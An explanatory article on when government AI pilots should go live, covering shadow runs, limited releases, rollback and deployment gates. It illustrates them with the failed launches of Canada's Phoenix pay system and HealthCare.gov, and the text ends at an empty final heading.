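# When should a public-service AI pilot go live? Launch criteria, shadow runs and rollback, with lessons from failed government systems

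## Pilots, launches and the decision between them

In a pilot, an agency uses a new system on a limited scale or for a limited time to help decide whether to use it more widely. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide for American public agencies, describes uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that range from website chatbots to fraud checks on benefit applications. Agencies often introduce such systems as pilots, but citizens can't tell from the word "pilot" whether a system can already affect them. It may run on old files and affect nobody, or it may refuse people money.

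### One tool in four stages

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 housing support claims a week. Caseworkers compare each claim form with payslips, a tenancy agreement and bank statements, then pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The office buys an AI tool that processes the same papers and drafts a recommendation for each claim.

The office first tries the tool on 2,000 claims that it closed last year. Experienced caseworkers have rechecked the files, so the office knows the right answer to each. No claimant can lose money through this offline test, because the claims have already been decided. However, the files contain bank statements, which a careless supplier could leak. The test also may not show how well the tool will handle next month's claims, which may differ from last year's if rents or rules have changed.

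The next stage is a shadow run. The office puts every new claim through the tool on the day it arrives and records the output, but does not act on it or show it to anyone handling the case, so caseworkers decide as before. These are live claims from people with rent due this month, but the tool cannot harm them through a decision as long as its output is kept out of casework. If a supervisor starts using the recommendations to settle hard cases, it is no longer a shadow run, even if it is still labelled as one in the project plan.

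In the third stage, 5% of claims, or 50 a week, go to caseworkers with the tool's recommendation attached. This is a limited release, also called a canary release, in which the office starts live use with a small share of users or cases and expands it in steps if results hold. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends refusal in four of every 100 claims, and caseworkers follow it. Two households a week then lose support that the office owed them, and each loses as much as it would under full use. At full use, with all 1,000 weekly claims going through the tool, 40 households a week would lose support, and by then the office may have moved the staff who knew how to do the work by hand.

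Suppose a caseworker notices in the third month that the tool counts one-off back pay as regular income. The office returns to its earlier process, which is called a rollback. A rollback requires a fallback, meaning a working route, usually staffed by people, that serves the public when the system is off. The office still has to find and correct the decisions, payments or advice that the fault has already affected. This is called remediation, and it may take months even if the tool can be switched off in an hour.

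### Three questions about a "pilot"

The office could truthfully call any of the first three stages a pilot. A live deployment is any use in which a system's output reaches members of the public or influences a decision about them, whatever the agency calls it. The limited release is therefore both a pilot and a live deployment, while the shadow run is only a pilot.

Whether the output reaches real people is the first test of which kind of pilot an agency is running. A chatbot on a public website meets this test as soon as the first visitor uses it, even if it is labelled "beta" and carries a disclaimer.

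The second question is whether the output changes what happens to them. Agencies often answer that a human makes the decision. But according to Srinivasan and Laird, one quality that sets AI apart from other digital technology is that people tend to defer to its judgment even when they are supposed to have the final say. An office should therefore assume that a recommendation on a caseworker's screen influences the decision, unless it has measured the effect and found none. If the answer to either question is yes, the use is a live deployment.

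The remaining question is whether the agency can undo the effect. The answer determines how sure the agency needs to be beforehand, though it doesn't change the classification. The benefits office can repay a household if it recorded which claims the tool was used on, but it can't reverse an eviction that followed a wrong refusal. Srinivasan and Laird recount that California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. As a result of its use, 1.1 million claims were invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. Paying those legitimate claimants later returns the money but doesn't undo whatever happened in the weeks they went without it.

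| Use of the tool | Does output reach the public? | Does it change what happens to them? | Can the office undo the effect? | Live deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on closed claims | No | No | No decision to undo; a data leak would be permanent | No |
| Shadow run on new claims | No | No | As for the offline test | No |
| Recommendations to caseworkers on 5% of claims | Not directly | Yes, where staff follow them | Partly, if the office logs each case | Yes |
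| Chatbot answering claimants' questions | Yes | Yes, where people act on the answers | Seldom, if users are anonymous | Yes |
| Automatic refusal letters | Yes | Yes | The payment, but not an eviction | Yes |

### What a deployment gate consists of

A deployment gate is a decision point between stages that a system may pass only if stated evidence exists and a named person approves. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sets out a detailed model with four phases (pilot, managed beta, beta and live) and a gate at each. The document carries the initials of Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology unit, but it is labelled a "reference release", so its requirements are best read as a pattern for departments to copy rather than as binding law.

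Before a managed beta, in which a limited number of users try the service under controlled conditions, CDDO expects results from representative test scenarios, a privacy assessment, an analysis of how attackers might abuse the system, and a rollback plan. It also offers a four-point scale for judging what a team tells its reviewers. A team scores one for saying "We have tested this" and four for describing what the testing showed, which control deals with the problem, who owns that control and how the team will revise it.

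A go/no-go criterion is a condition that decides whether the agency proceeds, repairs the system or stops. It should be fixed before testing, because people who have already seen a result of 91% can usually find reasons why 91% is enough. How strict it should be depends on the risk tier, which the agency assigns to each use according to the harm an error could do. CDDO has four tiers. Low-stakes summarising is in the lowest and needs only basic testing and usage logs. Benefits triage is in the third. Decisions that have legal consequences or affect vulnerable groups are in the fourth, where CDDO wants independent assurance and an external audit. The invented office's tool belongs in at least the third tier.

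The CDDO model is unclear about who decides whether a pilot goes live. In its description of governance, a departmental assurance board approves go-live, but its table of responsibilities makes a single official, the senior responsible owner, accountable for that decision and gives the board only a consulting role. If a department copied both passages, it would be unclear who had to sign off, and after a failure the board and the official could each blame the other.

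The decision-maker records the evidence, the decision and the reasons in writing. CDDO asks for a decision log at every gate, kept where others can find it. Srinivasan and Laird would go further by having agencies publish their reasoning when they proceed with AI and consider documenting the cases where they decide against it.

The last component is the power to stop. CDDO requires that a named person be able to pause, disable or roll back any AI component in use. It is less firm about decisions at the gates, because "stop" is an option at the pilot gate but the later gates list remedies, pauses, delays and reassessment instead. If reviewers can only postpone a launch, the project's supporters can wait until it is approved.

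An agency should settle whether AI suits the task before it builds or buys anything. Srinivasan and Laird propose four criteria: the evidence that this kind of system works for this use, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run and monitor the system, and the results of a risk assessment. The agency would then compare the AI option with alternatives, including ones that involve no technology. Virginia requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several solutions before they use it.

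### Britain's phases and service assessments

Britain has applied gates to online public services since 2014, long before generative AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the central unit behind the rules, divides the life of a service into discovery, alpha, beta and live. (A reorganisation of ministries in July 2026 put the unit's own future home in question, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).)

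In discovery, a team researches what users need and which laws or older systems constrain it. In alpha it builds prototypes to test its riskiest assumptions, usually over six to eight weeks, and expects to throw the code away. *How the alpha phase works*, the official guidance, gives the example of Britain's voter registration service. Its team knew that the service could not work without connecting to the systems of more than 400 local councils, so it spent alpha on that connection. The public should not have access to an alpha, and a team that lacks confidence at the end can stop altogether.

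Private beta is open to a limited number of invited users, and public beta is open to anyone who needs the service. Under *How the beta phase works*, a team replacing an older service keeps it running until the new one enters its live phase, so the public has a fallback throughout beta. To enter live, the team must be able to monitor the service, keep it available and continue security testing. *How the live phase works* also requires the team to make sure that support staff understand the online part.

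Calling the last phase "live" can mislead, because a private beta with real users is already a live deployment in the sense given above. Beta also takes up most of the time before full operation, according to *Assurance and approvals for agile delivery of digital services* (2026), guidance from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which reviews major government projects. The sequence leaves a gap for AI because the review that admits a service to private beta takes place at the end of alpha, when reviewers can see only a prototype and the version the public will first use may not exist yet. CDDO's managed beta partly fills this gap, because it comes before private beta and calls for tests of the service itself.

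The gates in the GDS system are service assessments, in which people outside the delivery team decide whether a digital service may enter its next phase. NISTA argues that outsiders may notice what the team has stopped seeing. According to the Department for Education's *Service assessments*, assessments take place at the end of alpha, private beta and public beta, while discovery gets a lighter peer review. The panel normally consists of a lead assessor, a user researcher, a designer and a technical lead, and the session lasts about four hours. The team demonstrates the service in the first half hour, and the panel asks questions for the rest of the session. *What happens at a service assessment* advises teams to include in the demonstration what happens to people who turn out to be ineligible or cannot supply a document.

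It judges the service against the 14 points of the Service Standard, which Civil Service World's *GDS to reinvent Service Standard* (2026) lists in full. They include whether the team understands its users, whether everyone can use the service, and whether it protects privacy and is reliable. No point deals directly with the accuracy of an AI model, so CDDO attaches AI evidence to the existing points. Accuracy and fairness figures fall under "define success", and rollback and fallback fall under reliability.

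The Department for Education's *Get an assessment report* lists the current ratings as green, amber and red, while older guidance has only "met" and "not met". Green lets the service continue. Amber means the service falls short in ways the panel does not consider critical. It may also continue, but the Department for Education's *Assess a service* gives the team three months to supply what was missing. Red keeps the service in its current phase until a panel has reassessed the red points. Amber is a sensible compromise for a confusing web form but carries more risk for an AI tool, since the service can reach more people while the team is still working on known faults. The *Standards and Testing Agency (STA) service Beta assessment* of October 2024 gave an amber rating to a service for administering primary school assessments.

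A service that does not pass its assessment will not appear on GOV.UK, the government's website, according to NISTA's August 2026 guidance. Assessment is also a condition of spending approval from the Cabinet Office. A cross-government panel assesses services that are likely to handle more than 100,000 transactions a year or that staff in several organisations will use. Departments assess the rest.

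However, it is unclear whether the duty covers some AI tools. *Check if you need to meet the Service Standard* makes assessment compulsory for central government services that are transactional, meaning that users exchange information, money, permission, goods or services, or submit personal details that change a government record. It lists websites and calculators as examples of non-transactional products. A chatbot that answers questions about benefits could be classed either way, because its users exchange information with it, but it changes no record and does much the same job as a web page. A department that classes the chatbot as non-transactional can launch it without an assessment, unless assessment is a condition of its funding.

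These rules may soon change. The Government Digital Service's *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (July 2026) announced a move away from a "static, assessment-led model" towards standards that support a service through its whole life. Officials had found that people associate the standard more with assessments at set delivery stages than with continuous improvement. Sam Roots, who has led several teams through assessment, complained in a comment on the announcement that some assessors had "blindly applied criteria and thresholds" that did not suit the service. The work is at an early stage, and the existing standard remains the baseline.

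### What older IT failures can teach about AI

Canada's Phoenix pay system, the American health insurance site HealthCare.gov and Australia's Robodebt scheme are useful cases, although none involved AI, because official inquiries recorded how people made the launch decisions. NISTA lists causes of failure that it considers common to all projects, including the lack of agreed measures of success, weak ownership by senior managers and ministers, too little experience of managing risk, and a failure to break the work into manageable steps. These causes all concern how people organise and decide, and a minister who has promised a launch date faces the same pressure whether or not the software uses AI.

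The comparison is weaker for testing. Conventional rule-based software normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who has seen it handle back pay correctly can expect it to do so again until someone changes the code or the data. A generative AI model may answer the same question differently on another day, or when the wording changes slightly, so testers need to run many trials and estimate error rates. Remediation may also be harder. A faulty rule affects everyone in the same circumstances, so an agency can search its records for them, but a model's scattered errors may have no common feature to search for.

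The system may also change after it has passed its gate, because many agencies rent AI models from suppliers, who can replace or adjust them. CDDO presumes that a service should pause after a supplier's change until the team has tested it again. In the highest tier, the service halts until the senior responsible owner signs it off. The invented benefits office would therefore need to keep caseworkers ready to take over whenever the supplier updates its model.

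Errors are also harder to see in generative chatbots than in conventional software, which often fails visibly, with a blank page or a rejected form. Chatbots can produce false information "framed as fact", as Srinivasan and Laird put it, and a caseworker or claimant has little reason to check a fluent wrong answer. The difference is one of degree, since a payroll program can also print a wrong figure that looks normal.

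Computers can calculate salaries, but Srinivasan and Laird argue that AI systems tend to be ineffective at predicting social outcomes such as child abuse risk or job performance. An agency that wants such a prediction may find, after careful testing and repair, that no version of the tool is fit to launch.

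## Canada's Phoenix pay system: launched after its pilot was cancelled

Phoenix is the payroll system that Canada's federal government has used since February 2016. It was not an AI system when it launched. IBM built it by adapting PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll package, to the government's pay rules. It replaced a 40-year-old system that served 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies.

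At the same time, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, moved the pay work of 46 organisations to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. This eliminated about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors, and created 550 posts at Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. The government expected to save about $70 million a year (in Canadian dollars, like all the amounts below), mainly because it would need fewer advisers.

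*Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) is the fullest account of the launch. The auditors read the emails of ten senior executives, including the three who ran the project, and interviewed officials in nine organisations. They found that the three project executives had launched the system knowing it had serious faults.

### A $274 million system on a $155 million budget

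In 2009 the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that controls federal spending, approved $155 million to build and install the software. In spring 2012 IBM put the cost at $274 million. The auditors found that the department did not consider asking for the additional $119 million. It also did not tell the Treasury Board that the approved sum would now buy a smaller system.

Instead, the executives worked with IBM to shrink the project until it fitted the budget. They assigned fewer people to it, left some functions untested and cut the planned gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. They also removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, which they meant to add only after all 101 organisations had moved to Phoenix. One of these was processing retroactive pay, which an employee may be owed after standing in for a superior.

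When Phoenix lacked a function, advisers had to do that work by hand, while the same programme was reducing the number of advisers. The executives never recalculated the savings, which assumed that automation would let each adviser look after more employees.

Cutting scope to meet a launch date can be sensible if the smaller system does the complete job for fewer people. Phoenix could have started with organisations whose staff had simple pay, for example. Instead, the executives cut functions and kept all 101 organisations in the launch.

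The auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had listed as ones advisers would need in 2016. Thirty were not in Phoenix when organisations started to use it. Of the other 81, 20% (about 16) had failed the department's own tests, and the department did not retest them. About two in five of the functions reviewed were therefore either missing or had failed their most recent test.

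The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It invited six organisations to join a final round of testing by pay advisers but did not complete it. Four of the six told the auditors that the pass-or-fail criteria were unclear.

### The cancelled pilot

The department had planned to try Phoenix in one department before using it across the government. The pilot would have shown whether the finished system worked in a real setting, without affecting pay that the old system was still processing. Any problems would have affected only the pilot department's employees.

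In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions. Rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, and they kept the launch date. The department did not assess what it would lose by going without a pilot.

If Phoenix was too unreliable to try on one department, its defects were also a reason not to launch it across 101 organisations. Eight months remained for repairs, and teams do often postpone a test while they fix something, but cancelling the pilot removed the department's chance to check the final version in real use. After June 2015 the department needed more evidence than before because it knew the system was failing, and it had just given up its best source. The repairs were not finished in time either, and in January 2016 officials acknowledged more than 100 outstanding defects.

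An agency can protect itself by deciding in advance that if it cancels a test because the system is failing, the system has failed that test and cannot launch until it passes. Under this rule, the Phoenix executives could still have cancelled the pilot in June 2015, but they could not have kept the February 2016 launch date.

### Warnings in the last eight months

By July 2015 the department also knew that the Pay Centre was struggling. Before centralisation, each adviser had handled the files of 184 employees on average. The department expected this to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to 400 once Phoenix was running, but advisers were handling only about 150. Many experienced advisers had not moved, and their replacements were still learning the job.

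At 150 files each, 460 advisers could handle 69,000 employees. They were already responsible for 92,000, and the department was about to transfer another 92,000 to them. Unless Phoenix made them faster, they could keep up with only three-eighths of the work. The executives did not hire more advisers or lower the number of files they expected each adviser to handle.

In January 2016 the organisations due to use Phoenix filled in readiness checklists. Some warned that errors in data transferred from the old system might leave hundreds of employees with the wrong pay, or none. The department summarised the checklists in dashboards, where it rated the organisations as ready in February. It could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings.

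The department had also hired a consultancy, S.i. Systems, for an external review. In a report dated 27 January 2016, the consultancy concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch in two waves as scheduled. However, the Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers and approved both the questionnaire and the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers also raised significant concerns about security and the lack of tested contingency plans, which are hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

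At about the same time, 14 departments and agencies told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns, including about incomplete and unsuccessful testing. On 29 January, its representatives responded at a meeting of more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run Canadian departments. The representatives said that the problems had been solved or that procedures were in place to solve them, and that staff had manual workarounds for the outstanding defects.

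They also argued that delay was risky. The department lacked the money and the advisers to keep the old system going, would have to ask the Treasury Board for more funds, and might wait a long time for another chance to launch. These constraints were real, but the department had caused the shortages of money and advisers itself by cutting the advisers' posts and choosing not to seek a larger budget. The deputy ministers could not block the launch anyway, because the meeting was only advisory.

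The Treasury Board Secretariat, worried by what departments were saying, had hired the consultancy Gartner to assess their readiness. On 11 February, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time, because testing was incomplete and defects might remain at launch. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old and new systems in parallel. The Phoenix executives did not consider these recommendations before they launched.

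On 18 February the Phoenix executives told their deputy minister that everything was ready. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, neither they nor the briefing papers mentioned the significant problems they knew about, and they did not tell him about the risks Gartner had identified. He had no independent source of advice. Phoenix executives, or people who reported to them, chaired most of the project's committees, and the department's internal auditors had never examined the project, although its files showed that four audits were intended. The Auditor General's office doubted that the executives themselves fully understood how bad the problems were, so they may not have deliberately deceived him.

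The first 34 organisations moved to Phoenix six days later. Nobody had documented the decision to go ahead. Project documents made the three executives responsible for it, so the auditors concluded that the executives had in effect decided to launch. Ferguson (2018), then Auditor General, told a Senate committee in his statement *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* that the decision was wrong based on the information available at the time.

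### Why there was no way back

The old software could not have served as a fallback without people who knew how to use it. The 55 organisations outside the Pay Centre had kept about 800 advisers in total, but the 46 inside it had given up theirs, and many of those advisers had not moved to Miramichi with the work. Restoring the old arrangement would have meant finding and retraining staff while employees waited for their pay.

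Public Services and Procurement Canada now acknowledges, in *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026), which draws on a 2018 independent review, that the project reduced capacity too early and left "no viable path to revert" if Phoenix failed. To be able to roll back, an agency has to keep paying for the old process until the new one has been shown to work. This postpones the savings, but the Phoenix budget included them from the first year.

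The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan dealt mostly with what to do if Phoenix stopped working altogether, but Phoenix kept running and produced wrong pay. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would continue to operate while staff resolved the problem, but the plan did not specify how they would fix it or who would be responsible. The department then sent the plan to the other organisations and asked them to write their own in the few days left before the launch.

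The remaining 67 organisations joined Phoenix on 21 April 2016, two months after the first wave. That interval was the last chance to limit the damage. The auditors later calculated that 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April, six weeks after the first wave. The executives may not have had that figure, but a deployment gate between the waves would have required them to look for it.

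### Errors, backlog and cost

The error rate rose after the second wave. The figures below for 2016 and 2017 come from the Auditor General's work on Phoenix, and those for September 2025 come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The latest count is Public Services and Procurement Canada's own, from its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

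| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2016 | Employees with an error in that day's pay | 30% |
| 19 April 2017 | Employees with an error in that day's pay | About 51% |
| 30 June 2017 | Overpayments and underpayments not yet corrected | Over $520 million |
| June 2017 | Outstanding pay requests | Over 494,500 |
| 30 September 2025 | Overdue transactions at the Pay Centre | 233,653, affecting 133,619 employees |
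| 25 March 2026 | All transactions waiting at the Pay Centre | 206,000, of which 132,000 were overdue |

The last two rows are not directly comparable. In late September 2025 the department counted 186,000 overdue transactions, while the auditors counted almost 234,000 six days later. One reason is that the department does not count the time it spends waiting for another organisation to send or correct documents. The auditors chose their method to reflect the view of employees, who are still waiting for correct pay during that time.

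The department says the service has improved a great deal, with waiting transactions down 65% since January 2018 and pay 98.4% accurate in 2025. The auditors, however, report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. The 98.4% and 29% figures may both be right. If 98.4% is the share of payments that are correct, and errors fall at random across 26 paydays, about a third of employees would still have at least one error in a year. Anyone setting an accuracy target for a payment system should therefore state whether it refers to the share of payments that are correct or the share of people paid correctly.

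Arianne Reza, the current deputy minister, told the parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the project failed because officials underestimated how hard it would be to centralise pay and replace the software at the same time. Her account helps explain why Phoenix was in trouble by 2015, but not why the executives launched it in that condition.

The repairs have cost far more than the $119 million that the department did not request in 2012. Alex Benay, then an associate deputy minister at the department, put the total at $5.1 billion (Duggan, 2025, *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*). The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union, puts spending since 2017 at nearly $5 billion.

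The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* lists $937.5 million for that year. About $166 million was for ordinary pay work that any system would need, which leaves about $771 million, or 11 times the annual saving the government had expected. The figure excludes damages and the cost of a replacement. Later totals may be harder to find, because the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of these costs, according to *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from PSAC, another public service union.

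### The replacement

In June 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced the final building and testing of Dayforce, a commercial system that will replace Phoenix and more than 30 separate personnel systems. The preliminary cost estimate is about $4.2 billion, excluding what departments and agencies will spend on moving to Dayforce. Detailed estimates are due by December 2026, and until the department delivers them, the project cannot receive more than the $565.9 million already approved.

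The plan restores much of what the Phoenix executives cut. Three organisations will pilot Dayforce, with launches planned for 2027–28. One is Public Services and Procurement Canada, which will test the system on its own staff's pay. The department also plans go/no-go points with objective measures and is designing a way to return to the older systems if Dayforce fails.

Testers have begun calculating the same employees' pay for the same periods in both systems and comparing the results, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). This is a form of shadow run, since Phoenix still issues the pay. The first round began in November 2025, and a larger one was scheduled for April to June 2026. CBC News' *Decentralizing pay support part of post-Phoenix test runs* (2026) reported that the government is also trying out decentralised pay support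 as part of the change. This would partly reverse the centralisation at Miramichi.

In January 2026 the department brought forward the date for moving everyone to Dayforce from 2034 to March 2031, partly because running two payroll systems for years is complicated and expensive. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test the system and clear the backlog, and that unresolved errors could pass into Dayforce. The department has said that if schedule pressure grows, it could ask for more time or money, which its predecessors did not consider in 2012, instead of cutting the scope.

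## HealthCare.gov: a fixed launch date and a staged replacement

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans buy private health insurance under the 2010 Affordable Care Act if their state does not run its own. It was not an AI system. It opened in 36 states on 1 October 2013, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The fullest account of the launch comes from the watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which interviewed 86 officials, contractors and others.

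A visitor first had to create an account and prove their identity. The site then checked their details against the records of other agencies, such as the tax authority, to work out whether they could buy a plan and whether they qualified for a subsidy. They could then compare plans and choose one, and the site sent the enrolment to the insurer. The company CGI Federal built the marketplace, and another company, QSSI, built the account system and the data hub that linked the site to other agencies. An applicant could not continue if any of these parts failed.

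### Who could have stopped the launch

The project was the responsibility of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. For most of the project, CMS had nobody in overall charge. In early 2013 it gave that role to its chief operating officer, who kept all her other duties, and did not formally announce the appointment.

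The nearest thing to a deployment gate was a security rule that requires a senior official to sign an authorisation accepting the risk before a federal computer system can operate. On 24 September the agency's chief information security officer warned that the marketplace did not reasonably meet security requirements, because testing was incomplete. CMS responded by having its head, Marilyn Tavenner, sign instead, as a more senior official. Three days after the warning, she approved the marketplace for six months, on condition that staff finished the security tests after the launch.

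### Warnings and tests before 1 October

CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. The consultancy TurningPoint sent 11 critical reports, which only technical staff saw. Another consultancy, McKinsey, presented its findings only to senior officials. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, told the inspector general that technical staff did not know what McKinsey had found.

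McKinsey delivered its warning in four briefings between 28 March and 8 April 2013, according to The Day's *Consultants warned of risks before HealthCare.gov's launch*. CMS then had six months to act on it. WAMC's *This Slide Shows Why HealthCare.gov Wouldn't Work At Launch* (2013) lists the main points, including too little time for testing, changing requirements and a plan to open everywhere on the same day.

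CMS had asked for one small part of the site, a simple tool that would let people create accounts before enrolment opened, to be ready on 1 July. A week after that date, its technical staff found 105 defects in the tool. The failure alarmed several offices, and CMS started cutting functions but did not reconsider the launch date.

CMS never completed an end-to-end test of HealthCare.gov, from creating an account to enrolling, because the parts arrived too late to test together. Its technical team told the inspector general that launching on time took priority over finding and fixing performance problems, and one official described the launch itself as a test.

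On 26 September, five days before the launch, CMS officials ran a limited load test, which measures how many people can use a site at once, and found that the site could support far fewer than planned. They immediately asked the hosting company to double the computing capacity in 72 hours. The company did so, and an official then told Tavenner that capacity was no longer a critical problem. But the account system suffered outages that weekend.

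### A date that the law did not set

The law required coverage to be available by 1 January 2014 but let the HHS secretary choose when enrolment would open. Some staff and contractors wrongly believed the law required the site to work by 1 October. Others feared a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the reform. The White House had publicly promised the date, so CGI Federal did not ask for more time.

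The inspector general found that CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay, so any go/no-go meeting in September would have been a formality. Yet CMS had launched an earlier website, for Medicare's prescription drug benefit, three weeks late. It later delayed the start of the 2015 enrolment period by a month, partly to finish building new functions.

When a launch date cannot move, the gate should decide how much to launch and to how many people. The team needs to have a smaller version ready and to agree in advance on the last day it can switch to that version. In the final weeks, CMS rushed to cut functions, including the Spanish-language site and a tool for previewing plans. But like the managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system, it did not reduce the number of people it would serve on the first day.

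It had several ways to start smaller:

- **Fewer states.** CMS could have opened the site to a few states at a time during October and November, while still offering everyone coverage from January.
- **Fewer functions.** The site could have opened for browsing only, with enrolment to follow. HHS had run a browsing site since 2010, and CMS added a simple shopping tool later in October. According to the Republican-led House Oversight Committee's *Behind the Curtain of the HealthCare.gov Rollout* (2014), an HHS official, Bryan Sivak, recommended that the department "declare victory without fully launching".
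- **A queue.** The site did have virtual waiting rooms, which at times held 40,000 people in the first days, as Computerworld reported. A queue protects a working system from crowds, but people who reached the front of this one still met faulty software.
- **Paper and telephone.** These routes could have served as a fallback only if they had worked without the website.

Applying by telephone or post did not avoid the faulty HealthCare.gov portal, because staff used the same portal to decide eligibility however a person applied. "At the end of the day, we are all stuck in the same queue," according to notes of an 11 October meeting in the House Oversight Committee's *HealthCare.gov Meeting Notes* (2013). Ten days later President Obama recommended applying by telephone or post. By December federal officials were advising those who helped applicants not to use paper forms, ProPublica reported,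 amid concern that some would not be processed before the deadline. An agency can check whether its fallback depends on the main system by switching that system off in a rehearsal and trying to complete a case.

### The first day and the first month

HealthCare.gov had 4.7 million visitors in its first 24 hours, according to the White House's *Americans Are Enrolling Through HealthCare.gov*. The site began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people were using it at once, five times the number expected, and officials publicly blamed the demand. ABC News' *Memo Reveals Only 6 People Signed Up for Obamacare on First Day* (2013) reports that 248 people had enrolled by the end of the second day.

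Demand was only part of the problem. The account system was the first bottleneck, because QSSI had built it on the assumption that people could look at plans without an account. CMS dropped the preview tool 11 days before the launch, but that tool would have required an account anyway, so the assumption was already wrong before the cut. An end-to-end test would probably have exposed the mistake. The marketplace software was also inefficient, and in some cases it queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two queries.

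HHS's policy research office, ASPE, published the first month's figures in *Health Insurance Marketplace* (2013). Readers can use them to compare HealthCare.gov with the sites that some states had built themselves, which opened for the same enrolment period.

| 1 October to 2 November 2013 | Federal site | State-run sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unique visitors | About 19.5 million | About 7.4 million |
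| Completed applications | 519,561 | 326,623 |
| People found eligible to buy a plan | 702,619 | 378,973 |
| People who chose a plan | 26,794 | 79,391 |
| Share of eligible people who chose a plan | 4% | 21% |

ASPE argued that a slow start was normal because people tend to sign up just before a deadline. A similar Massachusetts scheme had gained only 123 paying customers in its first month. But deadlines cannot explain why eligible people were five times as likely to choose a plan on the state-run sites as on the federal one. The faults on the federal site are the most likely main cause, though differences in publicity may explain some of the gap, since California alone spent $94 million on outreach.

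### The rescue

A small group of outside engineers joined the project on 18 October, the day after a government shutdown ended. Smith (2023), one of them, recalls that nobody on the team could see basic live measurements such as processor load or memory use. Contractors had some tools for monitoring their own parts of the system, but none could see the whole. Releasing a change meant taking the site down overnight. Releases often failed, and rolling them back took just as long.

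Near midnight the engineers persuaded CMS to let them bypass the release process and install a monitoring tool on some of the servers. Within moments they could see how slowly the site responded and how often requests failed. Until then, staff had learned of problems mainly from daily business reports. One member of the rescue team told the inspector general that they often learned from CNN that the site was down.

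On 22 October HHS announced that one person would oversee the repair. Nextgov's *Consultants warned administration about flawed HealthCare.gov business plan* (2013) describes Jeff Zients, a former Obama administration official, as leading the effort. Several layers of managers remained beneath him, but the people interviewed reported few problems over who decided what. CMS also hired QSSI to coordinate the contractors.

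The work moved to a single operations centre in Maryland. Team leaders set the tasks each day. One group worked on speed and capacity, and another on defects in the code. Policy staff sat nearby to explain what the software was supposed to do, and the call centres passed on problems that applicants reported. The team chose to repair the existing code because rebuilding it would have taken too long, but CMS also hired developers to prepare replacements for the weakest parts.

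The site was working 42% of the time in early November and above 90% of the time by the end of the month. It could then handle more than 35,000 people at once, far fewer than had arrived on the first day, so CMS put extra visitors in online waiting rooms and offered to email them when there was space. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan through the federal site by 28 December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment period.

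### Replacing the application in stages

Engineers can also use a limited release to replace a live system, keeping most new users on the old version at first. Before moving more people to the new version, they compare how many people in each group finish, how long they take and how many errors occur. Rollback is quick as long as the old version is still running, because they can send all new users there. They also need a plan for people who are halfway through an application, because the old version may not be able to read one started on the new version.

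CMS introduced its new application form, App 2.0, by type of user. In September 2014, it went to people who qualified to apply outside the main enrolment period because of a change in their lives. From 15 November, CMS used it for all new applicants. The September group gave the team real cases to learn from while few people were applying. CMS still needed load tests, because those cases could not show how the form would perform under November's heavier traffic.

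The U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* reports that the new application process launched in 2015 and that about 85% of people completed it, compared with 55% for the old one. The two groups applied at different times and may have had different circumstances, so the new process may not account for the whole improvement. Randomly assigning applicants to the old or new process would have been a fairer test.

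CMS was also stricter about readiness that year. In April it cut about half of the functions managers had requested, and it set 7 October as the last day for code changes other than fixes for problems found in testing. When a new login system was not ready in late summer, CMS adapted part of the old one for the November opening. It introduced the new system in February 2015 and finished moving users to it in March. The second enrolment period passed without a system outage.

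### The US Digital Service

In August 2014 the White House set up the US Digital Service to bring the rescue team's methods to other federal projects. Its first head was Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from the rescue. The Digital Service published the *Digital Services Playbook*, 13 "plays" for agencies that include putting one accountable leader in charge, building in short cycles and automating tests. The playbook also tells teams to test a service under load before the public launch and to monitor it in real time. However, the playbook is only advice, so it cannot block a launch as a British service assessment can.

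On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the organisation the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting programme. His order also created a temporary organisation inside the service, to close on 4 July 2026, but set no end date for the service itself. In February 2025, 21 of the service's staff resigned together in protest.

### Was launching right after all?

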